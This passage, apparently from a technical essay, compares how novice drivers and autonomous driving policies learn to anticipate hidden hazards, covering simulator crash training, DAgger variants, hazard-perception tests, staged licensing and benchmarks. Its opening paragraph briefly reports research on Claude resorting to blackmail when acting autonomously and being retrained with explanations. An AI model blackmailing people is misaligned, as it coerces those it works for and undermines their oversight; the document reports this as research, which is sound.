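There are good reasons not to expect the same result in driving. Claude acts by writing, so its reasons and its actions are both text. A driving model has to connect a sentence about a hidden pedestrian to a particular part of an image and then to a path in metres, and the SimLingo and Qwen results suggest that training on text often doesn't teach those connections. Claude also presumably already knew that blackmail is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues think that its earlier safety training had not covered situations where it acts on its own, so it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including stories about badly behaved AI. Reasons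 could help Claude apply something it already knew, but a driving model that can't tell whether a truck hides a crosswalk first has to learn to see the difference.

The researchers do not fully understand why their methods work, but an engineer training driving policies could copy their experimental design. The engineer would train two policies on the same careful drives past parked trucks, giving only one the reasons for slowing, and then test both on a left turn near the crest of a hill. Renz and colleagues made a similar comparison with SimLingo's commentary but did not report separate results for unfamiliar kinds of hazard.

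## Letting a learner make mistakes and be corrected

Explaining a danger doesn't always change how a learner drives, so some courses let new drivers make the mistake first. In a simulator, a driver passes a parked truck too fast, hits a pedestrian hidden behind it, finds out what went wrong and drives the same road again. DAgger gives an agent similar practice by letting the policy drive and having an expert supply the right action for the situations it gets into. For both people and agents, the correction has to address a moment when the crash was still avoidable and call for an action the learner could have known to take.

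### Crashing into a hidden hazard

SimRAPT, a simulator course for new drivers, is designed to cause crashes and near-crashes with hidden hazards. Vlakveld and colleagues gave the course to 18 young novices, then tracked their eye movements and those of 18 untrained novices in a different simulator. In near transfer scenes, the trained drivers looked at the hazardous area 84% of the time and the untrained drivers 57%. In far transfer scenes, the figures were 71% and 53%. Both differences were statistically significant.

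Kuipers and colleagues point out that these gains may not last, because participants took the test within an hour of the training. We also can't tell from the experiment how much the crash itself contributed, because the trained drivers got feedback as well. In a separate simulator study, RAPT-3, which uses photographs and no crashes, produced gains of 42 percentage points in near transfer and 33 in far transfer, compared with 27 and 18 for SimRAPT. The two studies used different drivers and scenes, and SimRAPT's untrained drivers already looked more often than RAPT-3's, which left less room to improve. Still, these figures are not evidence that a crash teaches people more than a good explanation does.

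*Evaluation of a Simulator Based, Novice Driver Risk Awareness Training Program* (Diete, 2008) tested an earlier version of SimRAPT. Twelve novices took the computer-based RAPT course and then drove a real car through a virtual world shown in a headset. They got feedback whenever they failed to look for a hazard. They later looked at more of the risky places than 12 untrained drivers did. The gain was larger than in earlier tests of the computer course alone, but not significantly so.

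In *Learning from errors in a driving simulation*, Ivancic and Hesketh tested more directly whether errors help people learn. One group drove a simulated route designed to cause errors, and another drove a route that was not. The group that made errors did better on later tests that resembled the training and used better strategies in an unfamiliar situation. They were also less confident in their driving afterward. The second route resembles ordinary supervised practice, or an expert's recordings, because little goes wrong and there is little to correct. The result also fits the finding that the Virginia teenagers who made more errors in early practice later crashed less.

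In the other experiment, people watched a video of a driver who either made errors or made none. Watching errors helped slightly on similar tests, but there was no sign that it helped on a new one, and it didn't affect confidence. People may therefore learn more from their own errors than from other people's, but this conclusion is tentative because the two experiments had different comparison groups.

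Vlakveld also expected a simulated crash to work partly by attaching a feeling of risk to situations like the one that led to it. *A First Step toward the Understanding of Implicit Learning of Hazard Anticipation* offers some support. People riding a simulated moped showed a skin response, a sign of arousal, earlier for hazards they had already encountered. The study left open whether the response carries over to similar hazards elsewhere.

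Experienced drivers show more of these skin responses to film than novices do, and *Long-lasting virtual motorcycle-riding trainer effectiveness* argues from this that just watching hazards on film is enough to make people better at avoiding accidents. But the finding shows that driving experience changes how people react to film, not that watching film improves driving. Horswill's six-week course is better evidence that film helps, since its clips of real crashes were followed by less hard braking in everyday traffic, although the course included other exercises too. *How Can On-Road Hazard Perception and Anticipation Be Improved?* reports that training tends to work better, and is more likely to carry over to the road, when it engages learners more, which would favour simulators over film.

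One simulated crash per type of hazard is probably too few. The Dutch course studied by Kuipers and colleagues took its crash scenarios from SimRAPT, but students practised them only once, early in their training. Kuipers and colleagues suggest this could be why the benefits disappeared after licensing, and propose spreading repetitions over the whole period of lessons. A Danish course described in *Training Report* includes some repetition. The learner drives past hidden pedestrians, watches a video with an expert's commentary and then goes through a replay of the drive. Its developers wanted to teach young drivers to respond to hazards as well as detect them, because a preparatory experiment had suggested that they needed help with both.

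It is also unclear whether drivers learn to be more careful from real crashes. In the Dutch data, drivers who had an accident in their first year reported more violations that year than accident-free drivers (2.57 against 1.99 on a 20-point scale). Kuipers and colleagues conclude that an accident does not change how much risk people take. But the violations could have come before the accident, so the data cannot show whether drivers became more careful afterwards.

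### How DAgger works

DAgger turns this kind of correction into a procedure:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive and record what it observes. In early rounds, the expert may take the controls some of the time.
3. For every recorded observation, ask the expert what it would have done, even where the policy did something else.
4. Add these observations and the expert's answers to all the earlier data.
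5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

After $N$ rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that performs best in a separate test. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, who introduced the method, proved that with enough rounds at least one of the policies satisfies approximately

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N$$

As before, $J$ is the expected cost of a drive with $T$ decisions, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected over the $N$ rounds. The exact bound has further terms, which shrink as $N$ grows.

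In the earlier example, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ gave behavioural cloning a worst-case extra cost of 10. If $u = 1$ and $\varepsilon_N$ is also 0.001, DAgger's bound is 0.1. DAgger's error rate $\varepsilon_N$ may well be higher, because the learner often gets into harder situations than the expert did. But the bound would still be only 1 if $\varepsilon_N$ were ten times as high, and $\varepsilon_N$ would have to be a hundred times as high for the bound to reach 10.

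The proof assumes that the expert can give a useful answer in any situation, and that the training method does nearly as well over many rounds as the best fixed policy. It also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. A minute of driving at 20 decisions a second has 1,200 decisions, so the proof requires more than a thousand rounds even when $u = 1$. The driving systems described below used between one and five. The bound explains why DAgger should help, but it doesn't guarantee that any of these cars is safe.

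The advantage over cloning also disappears if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive even when the expert takes over afterward. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and $uT\varepsilon$ becomes $T^2\varepsilon$, the same as for cloning.

### Corrections that would not have prevented the crash

Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found in *RoG-DAgger* that the expert often can't rescue a policy that is about to crash. They looked at 68 routes on the Bench2Drive benchmark that had been failed by SimLingo, the driving model that learned to comment on its actions. Collisions caused 53 of the failures (78%). All but a few were with other vehicles, and only one was with a pedestrian. SimLingo often got into situations with a short time to collision, but its training data contained few of them because its expert rarely did.

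DAgger seems like the obvious remedy, and recent driving versions save effort by keeping only a few seconds around each takeover, when control passes from the policy to the expert. Zhong and colleagues checked what the expert would have done in the two seconds before a collision. They projected each of its plans forward with a simple physical model of the car, assuming that other road users kept their steering and pedals unchanged. The expert's plan still led to a predicted collision in 29.6% of these moments. The rate was 43.2% in the last second and about 11% in the second before that, calculated from the published counts.

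The usual expert, a program called PDM-Lite, drives very well by itself, but it follows a fixed path and brakes fully when it predicts a collision. Braking may not be enough if another car is about to hit it from the side. PDM-Lite seldom gets into that position, so this weakness hardly affects its own driving, but it matters when the expert has to rescue a worse driver.

### Three repairs

Zhong and colleagues gave the expert more ways to avoid a collision. If braking alone wouldn't prevent one, the expert considers paths shifted sideways by up to 3 metres, in 20 cm steps, away from the direction the other road user is moving. Inside a junction, where a stopped car could be in the way, it also considers continuing at a quarter or half of its current speed. It chooses the first option that avoids every predicted collision without leaving the lane by more than a small margin, and brakes fully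 if it finds none.

They also changed when the expert takes over. The policy stays in control as long as braking would still prevent the collision. After that, the expert normally takes over about a second before the collision would happen, if it has found another way to avoid it. Taking over earlier would keep the policy from reaching situations where it needs help, and waiting longer could leave the expert with no escape to demonstrate. The researchers call the last moment when a workable plan exists the point of no return. It is only an estimate, because other drivers may react and the expert doesn't try every possible manoeuvre.

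These rescues prevent crashes that the policy would otherwise have had, so the researchers ran another set of drives in which the expert stepped in only after a collision or other violation. From these drives, they kept the two seconds before and the two seconds after each takeover. In both sets, the expert also took over when a car had stood still for ten seconds without good reason, which provides examples of recovering from the inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues described.

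Finally, the expert ignores road users outside the 110-degree view of the policy's camera, much as in *LEAD*. Zhong and colleagues also discarded pre-collision frames in which the policy couldn't yet see the road user it was going to hit.

This produced about 51,000 new training examples, which at 20 frames a second would be about 43 minutes of driving. The researchers mixed in one part of SimLingo's original data for every three parts of new data, to keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned. On four processors, collecting the corrections took about 15 hours and training on them took three to four hours, compared with 35 hours for the original training.

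### What the corrections achieved

The table gives results on Bench2Drive, including results for versions of the method with one part left out. The researchers started from their own copy of SimLingo with a newer language model.

| Training | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo copy before correction | 86.59 | 66.36% |
| Ordinary DAgger with PDM-Lite | 87.85 | 66.66% |
| RoG-DAgger without the extra escape options | 88.71 | 68.94% |
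| RoG-DAgger without the new takeover timing | 88.65 | 69.86% |
| RoG-DAgger without the limited view | 88.96 | 69.86% |
| RoG-DAgger without frames from before takeovers | 88.05 | 68.04% |
| RoG-DAgger, complete | 90.34 | 73.51% |

Ordinary DAgger made almost no difference to the share of successful routes, even though its expert, PDM-Lite, was the better driver. PDM-Lite succeeds on 92% of the routes, while the new expert, which sees less, succeeds on 82%. An expert's driving skill evidently doesn't guarantee that a learner will benefit from its corrections. The comparison between the three repairs is less informative because each adds only about eight to ten successful routes out of the benchmark's 220, and policies can differ by chance from one training run to the next.

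The corrections helped more on long drives, as we would expect if they reduce compounding errors. On Longest6 v2, whose routes are about ten times as long, the driving score rose from 22 to 44. SimLingo had reached 30% of its expert's score there, while the corrected model reached 80% of the score of its own expert, which was weaker than SimLingo's. On Fail2Drive, a benchmark of unfamiliar situations, the success rate rose from 55% to 66%, but it stayed at about 80% on familiar versions of the same situations.

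Some of this may be general caution. In one group of unfamiliar scenes, a combined score fell from 86.8 to 80.7, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that the model had become too hesitant near roadworks. The gains on Bench2Drive were mostly in merging and overtaking. In emergency braking scenes, the corrected model succeeded 85.0% of the time, slightly less than the 88.3% reported for the original SimLingo. The method clearly improves how a car handles visible traffic, but the results provide much less evidence about hidden hazards.

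### When the mistake comes before the hazard is visible

Suppose that a car passes the truck at 50 km/h, that it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and that a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. Even with no delay at all, the car needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 12 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h unless it can steer around them. At 45 km/h, it would just stop in time. For braking, the point of no return came while the pedestrian was still hidden, and the only useful correction is to arrive more slowly.

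RoG-DAgger can't teach this, because it throws away frames in which the pedestrian isn't visible yet. Zhong and colleagues sensibly discarded them because their expert can't see the pedestrian either and would have driven on at full speed. But these are the only frames in which slowing down would have helped. To use them, an engineer would need an expert that slows even when nobody is behind the truck, like the one Luo and colleagues used.

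A driving instructor has the same choice. "You couldn't see the crosswalk, so you should have slowed down" describes something the driver could have done with what they knew, and it also applies the next time a truck blocks the view. "Watch out for that pedestrian" is useless advice if the pedestrian was out of sight. SimRAPT presumably needs feedback as well as a crash because a driver who only crashes might conclude that they should brake harder next time.

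### Correcting the steering but not the speed

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, used DAgger to improve openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that stays in its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at junctions. They let it drive through computer reconstructions of real streets. A program with access to the map then drew a path to bring the car back to the intended route over two to three seconds. The program gave no correction if the car was too far off course or would have had to swerve too sharply. The corrections never included slowing down.

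The table shows how many of 433 test scenes each version failed, and why. The figures for the corrected versions are rounded averages over three training runs.

| Version | Left the road or route | Front collision | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as released | 132 | 38 | 77 |
| After training on human recordings | 56 | 15 | 20 |
| After correction of its own driving | 16 | 15 | 4 |
| The same, without the rule for following other vehicles | 19 | 76 | 8 |

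The policy improved at what the corrections covered. It left the road or route much less often, but front collisions stayed at 15. Most of its protection against front collisions comes from a hand-written rule that limits its speed behind other vehicles, and removing that rule raised them to 76. The rule only works when the system detects a vehicle ahead, so it would not slow the car for a pedestrian behind a truck. Adding speeds from human recordings to the training either brought no measurable gain or made performance worse.

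The method's five rounds of driving and training took about 36 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), roughly half of what RoG-DAgger needed, and the final training took only one GPU-hour. Gao and colleagues chose their settings using results on these 433 scenes, so the scores may be slightly inflated, but the system also came third in a competition with a private test. The other vehicles in the reconstructions replay their recorded movements. If the policy slows unexpectedly, the car behind does not slow with it, so these scenes are poorly suited to teaching or testing braking.

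### Correction without an expert

An expert isn't always available to correct the learner. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) trains driving models without one. Each model predicts the car's path for the next six seconds. During training, the car follows the start of that path, and the model predicts again from where the car ends up. Training compares every prediction with the path the recorded driver took, so the model learns to return to that path after drifting away.

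This can go wrong if training adjusts all the predictions jointly, because it can then reduce a later error by changing an earlier prediction so that the car ends up somewhere easier to predict from. The model then learns to avoid difficult positions without learning to recover from them. Yadav and colleagues found that models trained this way had the fewest collisions when they made new predictions at the same rate as in training. Treating each new position as a fixed starting point largely solved the problem.

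When models made a new prediction every half second, the method reduced collisions by 17 to 35% on three datasets. On one of them, nuScenes, conventionally trained models collided 2.97% of the time with a single prediction and 3.95% with one every half second. The new training changed these rates to 2.96% and 3.08%. It removed nearly all of the extra collisions caused by accumulating errors, but not the collisions that occurred even with a single prediction.

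That limit is especially important at the truck. The recorded driver's path is the only standard of correctness, so if the driver passed the truck at full speed, training pulls the model back towards full speed. The other road users also repeat their recorded movements, so a pedestrian who didn't step out in the recording won't step out in training.

### Learning from penalties

Reinforcement learning lets the policy try actions and rewards or penalises it for the outcomes. Nobody needs to demonstrate caution, because a policy that keeps hitting pedestrians at hidden crosswalks can learn from the penalties to slow down. The penalty is probably the closest thing in these methods to the feeling of risk in Vlakveld's definition.

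*Robust autonomy emerges from selfplay* describes a policy that learned by driving among other simulated agents and averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. Its training included uncertainty about things a driver can't see, so the policy had to deal with hidden road users from the start. But Gao and colleagues note that methods of this kind need a very large amount of simulated driving, and that several of them receive the positions of other road users directly instead of camera images. Yadav and colleagues add that the rewards are hard to tune and that the resulting policies often do worse outside the simulator.

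A less demanding option is to begin with imitation and refine the result with reinforcement learning. TakeVLA, another 2026 system built on SimLingo, combines expert takeovers with general warnings, such as "decelerate", for the moments before them. It then practises in reconstructions of the difficult scenes. Zhong and colleagues argue that one warning can't be enough, since two situations that both call for slowing may need different paths. Yet by their own figures, TakeVLA completed 73.73% of Bench2Drive's routes and RoG-DAgger 73.51%. Either vague warnings are more useful than they seem, or the reinforcement learning made up for them. MindDrive, which uses penalties for traffic violations, completed 55.09%, but it began with a different model, so its score is weak evidence about the method.

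How cautious the policy becomes depends on numbers that the engineer chooses. Suppose that every second of delay costs 1 point, that slowing at the truck takes 2 seconds, and that a pedestrian steps out too late for a fast car to stop at one truck in 10,000. If hitting someone costs $C$ points, slowing pays only if

$$\frac{C}{10{,}000} > 2, \qquad \text{so } C > 20{,}000$$

With a lower penalty, the best policy drives past at full speed. Even with the right penalty, the policy passes an average of about 10,000 trucks before it meets one such pedestrian. An engineer can speed this up by sending a pedestrian out at every tenth truck, but with $C$ still above 20,000, the policy would then accept a half-hour detour to avoid a single truck. If the hazard is more common in training than on the road, the engineer has to lower the penalty in proportion.

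The penalty also arrives late. If the car should have slowed three seconds before the crash, and it makes 20 decisions a second, the training method has to link the penalty to a decision made 60 steps earlier. *The resets project* makes this easier by saving the state of the simulation shortly before each crash and restarting the policy from there, much as a SimRAPT learner repeats the drive. The restart has to be early enough for braking to prevent the crash. At 50 km/h, a car half a second from impact is 7 metres away and can't stop in time. In the truck example, the restart has to come before the pedestrian is visible.

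### How many crashes a learner needs

People seem to need far fewer crashes than these policies do. Collisions account for nearly half of RoG-DAgger's new examples, and each collision supplied at most four seconds of driving, so there must have been at least 300 collisions. A novice in a simulator course probably crashes only a handful of times. But the novice has known for years how pedestrians behave, has crossed roads on foot, and can understand an explanation of why a crash happened. The policy was also learning about merging, overtaking and red lights from the same data, which makes the comparison a little unfair.

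The difference is even greater for film. A person who watches another driver hit a pedestrian knows not to copy the driver, and can work out what the driver should have done earlier. A behaviourally cloned policy trained on the same film learns to do what the driver did. To make crash footage useful for training the policy, someone has to remove the driver's actions or replace them with ones that would have prevented the crash, starting several seconds before the pedestrian comes into view.

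## Testing a learner and widening its freedom in stages

Licensing authorities decide whether a learner may drive alone based partly on a test, and many then restrict new drivers to easier driving for a year or so. Developers of driving agents can copy both practices, but an agent, like a person, can pass a test without having the skill it is meant to measure.

### How a licence test works

In February 2026, Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, published Raftery and Wundersitz's *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*. It describes how developers usually build these tests. They film ordinary driving, often for hundreds of hours, and experts pick out moments when the camera car had to brake or swerve. Novices and experienced drivers then try the clips, and the developers keep the clips on which experienced drivers do better. Some developers also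 drop a hazard if fewer than about 85% of experienced drivers spot it.

This process would probably exclude the parked truck. If nobody stepped out during filming, the camera car had no reason to brake. In Pradhan's simulator, fewer than three in ten drivers in their twenties looked past the truck, so a clip of it might well fall short of 85%. Tests built this way mostly measure how soon people notice a danger that is already developing.

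In the British test, people respond when they see a hazard develop. Each hazard has a scoring window that opens when the first signs appear and closes when it would be too late to avoid a collision. The window has five segments, and a response earns from five points in the first to one point in the last. A response before the window opens earns nothing, which could penalise someone who anticipates the danger unusually early. Raftery and Wundersitz report that this has not distorted results in the tests researchers have checked.

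In the other common format, the video stops and viewers predict what happens next. This separates novices from experienced drivers if the screen goes blank, but not if the paused picture stays visible, probably because everyone then has time to search it. Two studies have compared this format with reaction times on the same clips. In one, with drivers from Spain, China and Britain, only the prediction questions separated the two groups. In the other, both formats did, and the difference was larger for reaction times. Raftery and Wundersitz consider both formats valid. The prediction format looks more promising for latent hazards, since the second study suggested that it suits less obvious hazards better.

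### What a bad result predicts

The review describes a 2015 study of young Queensland drivers led by Mark Horswill. Drivers had 21% more crashes over the next 12 months for each extra second they took to respond in the licence test, after adjusting for age, sex and how much they drove. The researchers also identified the pass mark that best separated drivers who crashed from those who didn't. Drivers below it were 25% more likely to crash in the following year. That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the mark using the same crashes. The study also relied on drivers to report their own scores and crashes.

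Official records give a stronger result, at least for some drivers. In the DRIVE study, Ivers, Stevenson and colleagues linked the hazard test attempts of 20,822 new drivers in New South Wales to police-reported crashes. According to the Austroads review, drivers who had failed at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.63). The increase was confined to men, and a single failure made no clear difference. All of these drivers eventually passed, but passing after two or more failures evidently did not make them as safe as those who passed first time. In California, by contrast, scores on RAPT's own tests did not predict crashes.

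A test can predict crashes without preventing them. TRL, the British transport research laboratory, set out the case for adding hazard perception to the licence test, which was that drivers with poor hazard perception have more accidents and that training improves it. Britain added the test while a large survey of new drivers was under way, so Wells and colleagues (2008) could compare people who had taken it with people who had qualified just before it was introduced. Raftery and Wundersitz put the difference at 3% fewer first-year crashes, counting only those that did not happen during low-speed manoeuvres and for which the driver accepted some blame. But Castro, Muela and colleagues (2020), in *Hazard Perception and Prediction test for walking, riding a bike and driving*, quote an estimated reduction of 11.3%. They describe this as covering crashes on public roads, excluding low-speed ones,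 and don't mention blame, which may explain some of the gap.

The survey was too small to establish an effect of 3%. If new drivers have a 19% chance of a collision in their first year, as the British trial estimated for young men, a study needs about 73,000 people in each group to detect a 3% reduction and about 5,000 to detect an 11.3% reduction. The survey had about 10,000 replies six months after the driving test and 3,600 after a year. The comparison was not randomised, and fewer than half of the people sent the first questionnaire returned it. The hazard perception test may well have helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

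Raftery and Wundersitz think any real benefit of the test probably comes mainly from making people who fail wait longer before driving alone. The test would then be a form of staged licensing, and its benefit might not come from better hazard perception.

### Practising for the test

People can also improve their scores without becoming safer. In one Australian experiment, students who received no training were 0.12 seconds faster when they retook a hazard test an hour later. At the Queensland rate of 21% per second, that improvement would correspond to about 2% fewer crashes, but there is no reason to expect that taking a test twice prevents crashes. Queensland and Tasmania allow unlimited attempts with no waiting period, so candidates who keep retaking the test could also start to remember the clips. Drawing each test from a large pool of clips makes this harder.

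People can score points on a hazard test by guessing. Castro and colleagues showed people 60 clips, all hazardous, and asked whether they had seen the hazard. Anyone who said yes then chose between three descriptions of what might happen next. Someone who always says yes and guesses will average 3.3 out of 10. On the clips filmed from a car, experienced drivers averaged 8.4, and people with no driving licence averaged 6.7. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the experienced drivers knew the answer about 75% of the time and the non-drivers about 50%. The test does measure something that drivers have more of, but a score of 5 or higher doesn't necessarily show much skill.

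### Limits on night driving and passengers

Staged licensing, usually called graduated driver licensing, makes less depend on a single test. Learners must first practise under supervision for a minimum period. They may then drive alone, but for the first year or so they may not drive late at night or carry young passengers unless an older adult is in the car. *Novice drivers* (Kinnear, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013) proposed such a system for Britain. Learners would practise for at least 12 months, including 100 hours by day and 20 by night. For the next 12 months, they could not drive between 10 pm and 5 am without a passenger over 30, and new drivers under 30 could not carry anyone else under 30.

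The evidence for staged licensing is much better than the evidence for training. Kinnear and colleagues found that it had reduced new drivers' collisions wherever governments had introduced it, including places where people start driving at 17 or 18. It also works for older novices, and stricter versions work better. *Learning to Drive Safely* concluded in 2016 that no other measure had been shown to make young novices safer. For Britain, Kinnear and colleagues estimated that strict limits on night driving and passengers for drivers aged 17 to 19 could prevent 41 deaths and 3,809 casualties a year. A weaker version, with a shorter curfew and one young passenger allowed, could prevent 28 deaths and 2,035 casualties a year.

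These rules work partly by keeping novices off the road, and the usual objection is that they do only that, without making anyone a better driver. *Learning to Drive Safely* says it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from later licensing, more practice or less exposure to risk. Suppose a tenth of a novice's miles are at night, and each is three times as dangerous as a mile by day. A complete ban on night driving then removes 10% of the miles and 25% of the crashes. Crashes per mile fall by 17%, although the novice's skill is unchanged. To find out whether drivers have improved, researchers have to compare crash rates for daytime miles only.

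A simple crash count can be misleading. Under Britain's New Drivers Act, people who commit enough offences in their first two years of driving lose their licence and have to pass the test again. Collisions among young drivers fell after the law came in, but collisions per licensed driver rose, because fewer 17- and 18-year-olds were getting licences. Kinnear and colleagues concluded that any safety benefit came mainly from deterring people from driving.

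Less exposure is still a benefit if it prevents crashes rather than delaying them, and New Jersey's records suggest that it merely delays only some of them. For drivers licensed at 17, the crash rate rises 24% when they move to a full licence after a year, to about 172 per 10,000 drivers, which is still well below the 256 of their first month. By then they have had a year of practice in easier conditions. Their travel is restricted during that year, but Kinnear and colleagues found little sign that this reduces young people's employment, though they describe the evidence on some concerns about the restrictions as thin.

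### Driving where something has changed

Fail2Drive, the benchmark of unfamiliar situations on which RoG-DAgger's corrections helped SimLingo, is the nearest thing to a test of transfer for agents. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination. One contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other changes one thing about it, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. Developers may not train on the changed scenes, which fall into 17 types.

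On average, the seven learned models in the original study succeeded 22.8% less often when the scene changed. The table shows four of those models, a program with hand-written rules, and a newer model called BevAD, whose scores come from *AutoAgent0* (2026).

| Driver | Success, familiar scene | Success, changed scene | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 20% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 31% |
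| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 32% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 18% |
| Hand-written rules | 97.0% | 95.3% | 2% |

The researchers extended the rules to handle the new scenes, so the last row shows that the routes are passable, not that rules generalise well. PlanT 2.0 had the largest fall even though the simulator gives it the true position of every object, so errors in perceiving objects do not explain the fall.

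On a measure that combines success with the driving score, the four models from the original study scored 7.2% lower when the car had to slow for something that looked different, and 53.6% lower when the change called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. This resembles the human pattern of better near transfer than far transfer, although the researchers did not design the categories for that comparison.

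Some failures suggest which cue the model had been using. PlanT 2.0 handled one roadworks scene perfectly, but it failed every time once the researchers removed the cones, even though the large warning sign was still there. TransFuser++ failed every time the sign was missing. When pedestrians were walking along the road ahead, SimLingo collided in 87% of the scenes, and its commentary often described following a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

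Fail2Drive also includes scenes that call for no reaction, such as roadworks in another lane. Most models did well on these, but SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower. The benchmark's main weakness as a test of hazard anticipation is that nearly all the hazards described are in plain view, so a car can succeed without allowing for hidden ones.

### Better scores from the same policy

A car's score can also rise without any change to its policy. *AutoAgent0* adds extra detectors and a rule-based checker around a trained policy. If the checker rejects the planned path, a general-purpose AI model helps find another. On Fail2Drive, this setup nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, although some cars then stopped and could not find a way to continue.

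*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined trained policies with separately programmed skills for merging, passing obstacles and obeying traffic rules. Coding agents improved these skills after studying recorded drives on Bench2Drive and then on Fail2Drive. SimLingo's success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 67% to 89%, and success rates also rose on Fail2Drive. Because the agents had studied drives on Fail2Drive, it was no longer an unfamiliar test for this system. Longest6 is a better measure of progress because the researchers kept it out of development. SimLingo's driving score on Longest6 rose from 22 to 47, so much of the improvement was not specific to the scenes the agents had studied.

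Engineers deciding whether to release a car should test the whole car, including its safeguards. But to find out whether hazard training taught the policy anything, they have to test the policy without those safeguards.

### Hazard tests for models that read images

COOOL (Challenge Of Out-Of-Label) tests whether software can recognise dangers that its developers never listed. *2COOOL* (2025) describes it as a set of more than 200 dashcam videos, some with unusual hazards such as kangaroos, smoke or drifting plastic bags. The original paper, *COOOL* (2024), sets three tasks: detecting when the driver began to react, identifying the hazardous objects and naming them. It lists predicting hazards before they occur as a future use. For now, a good score shows that a model can recognise strange objects, which is a different skill from anticipating a pedestrian hidden behind a truck.

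Hazards fill so much of the COOOL footage that a model could score well by constantly raising the alarm. In *Vision and Language*, Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) added enough ordinary driving to make about half of the frames harmless. They tested a simple detector that measures whether an image is closer to a phrase such as "hazard on the road" or to "normal driving scene". They also gave a path planner a general summary of the scene from a vision-language model, but its planned paths did not improve, so recognising that a scene is risky is evidently not enough to plan a better response.

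Detectors of this kind can react to the wrong thing. In *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, Richards (2026) degraded 2,000 road images in seven ways, and on average the verdict changed in 14.4% of cases. Most kinds of damage made the detector miss hazards. Covering part of the picture mainly caused false alarms, with 15.3% of verdicts changing from safe to hazardous and only 2.5% the other way. The covered patches had nothing to do with the road, so a tester would need to compare them with real obstructions before concluding that the detector anticipates hazards hidden from view.

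A high score on BD-HazardVLM, the set of 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, can mean little. The three models correctly judged whether a scene contained a hazard 88.0 to 89.2% of the time, but answering "hazard" every time would have scored 89.0%, because only 55 scenes had none. Al Maruf and colleagues also asked the models how severe each hazard was. The most accurate model on that question, at 61.2%, identified none of the 58 most severe cases. The driving models that planned well from their own speed and route succeeded in a similar way, since the most common situations determined the score in both cases. A benchmark should therefore report scores for hazardous and harmless scenes separately, along with the score of a model that ignores the image.

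### Widening an agent's freedom

Driverless taxi services already expand in stages. A company usually begins with a safety driver behind the wheel in part of one city. It later removes the driver, then extends the service to more streets, longer hours, faster roads and worse weather. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment.

Zhong and colleagues note that driving models in current research still learn mostly by imitating recorded experts. Commercial services combine learned components with safeguards, and outsiders can rarely tell how much of the driving comes from imitation. A service's crash record therefore reflects the whole system and is only weak evidence about imitation learning.

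Staged licensing restricts new drivers partly because they improve during the restricted year. A policy that has stopped training does not improve, so the comparison is imperfect. Restrictions still limit the harm the policy can do while engineers collect evidence, but that evidence has to come from the conditions the company wants to add, so a good record in daylight is not a reason to allow driving at night.

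Crash counts alone can take a long time to show that a driving system is safe. If a service drives $n$ miles without a particular kind of crash, we can be 95% confident that the true rate per mile is below about $3/n$. To show that such a crash happens less than once in 10 million miles, the service needs about 30 million miles without one. If a tenth of its miles are at night, it needs about 300 million miles in all to show the same for night driving. A software update in the meantime makes the earlier miles less relevant. Simulation and closed tracks therefore have to supply most of the evidence about rare dangers, and measurements on real roads can show whether the simulation was realistic.

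A company also needs a rule for withdrawing freedom it has granted. Britain's New Drivers Act is such a rule for people, and about 2% of new drivers lose their licence under it. Unlike one driver's bad habits, a fault in a policy is shared by every car running it, so the restriction has to apply to all of them.

### A release check for the truck

Suppose a company wants its cars to pass trucks parked beside crosswalks with nobody on board, on roads with a limit of 50 km/h. It decides that a car must be able to stop for a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead. If detection and the brakes take 0.2 seconds and the car then slows at 8 metres per second squared, its speed $v$ must satisfy

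$$0.2\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 8} \le 10$$

which gives about 11.1 metres per second, or 40 km/h. For a pedestrian who steps out 5 metres ahead, the limit would be 27 km/h. The company has to choose the distance before it sees any results, because no practical speed protects someone who steps out right in front of the bumper.

Engineers who did not train the policy then build 900 simulated runs with varied trucks, streets and light. In 300, the truck hides an empty crosswalk. In another 300, a pedestrian steps out from behind the truck when the car is 10 metres away. In the last 300, the truck stands against a barrier that nobody could cross. "Slowed" means the car was at 40 km/h or less by the 10-metre point. The table gives invented results for four policies.

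| Policy | Slowed, empty crosswalk hidden | Collisions, pedestrian steps out | Slowed, nothing hidden | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 | 20 | Test on other hazards |
| B | 300 | 0 | 270 | Safe here, but slows for almost any truck |
| C | 240 | 58 | 20 | Retrain |
| D | 60 | 0 | 15 | Look for a fault in the test |

With no collisions in 300 runs, the company can be 95% confident that policies A and B would collide in fewer than about 1% of runs like these. B might be acceptable on streets where slowing for every truck does little harm, but the company has no reason to expect B to slow for a hedge that hides a crosswalk.

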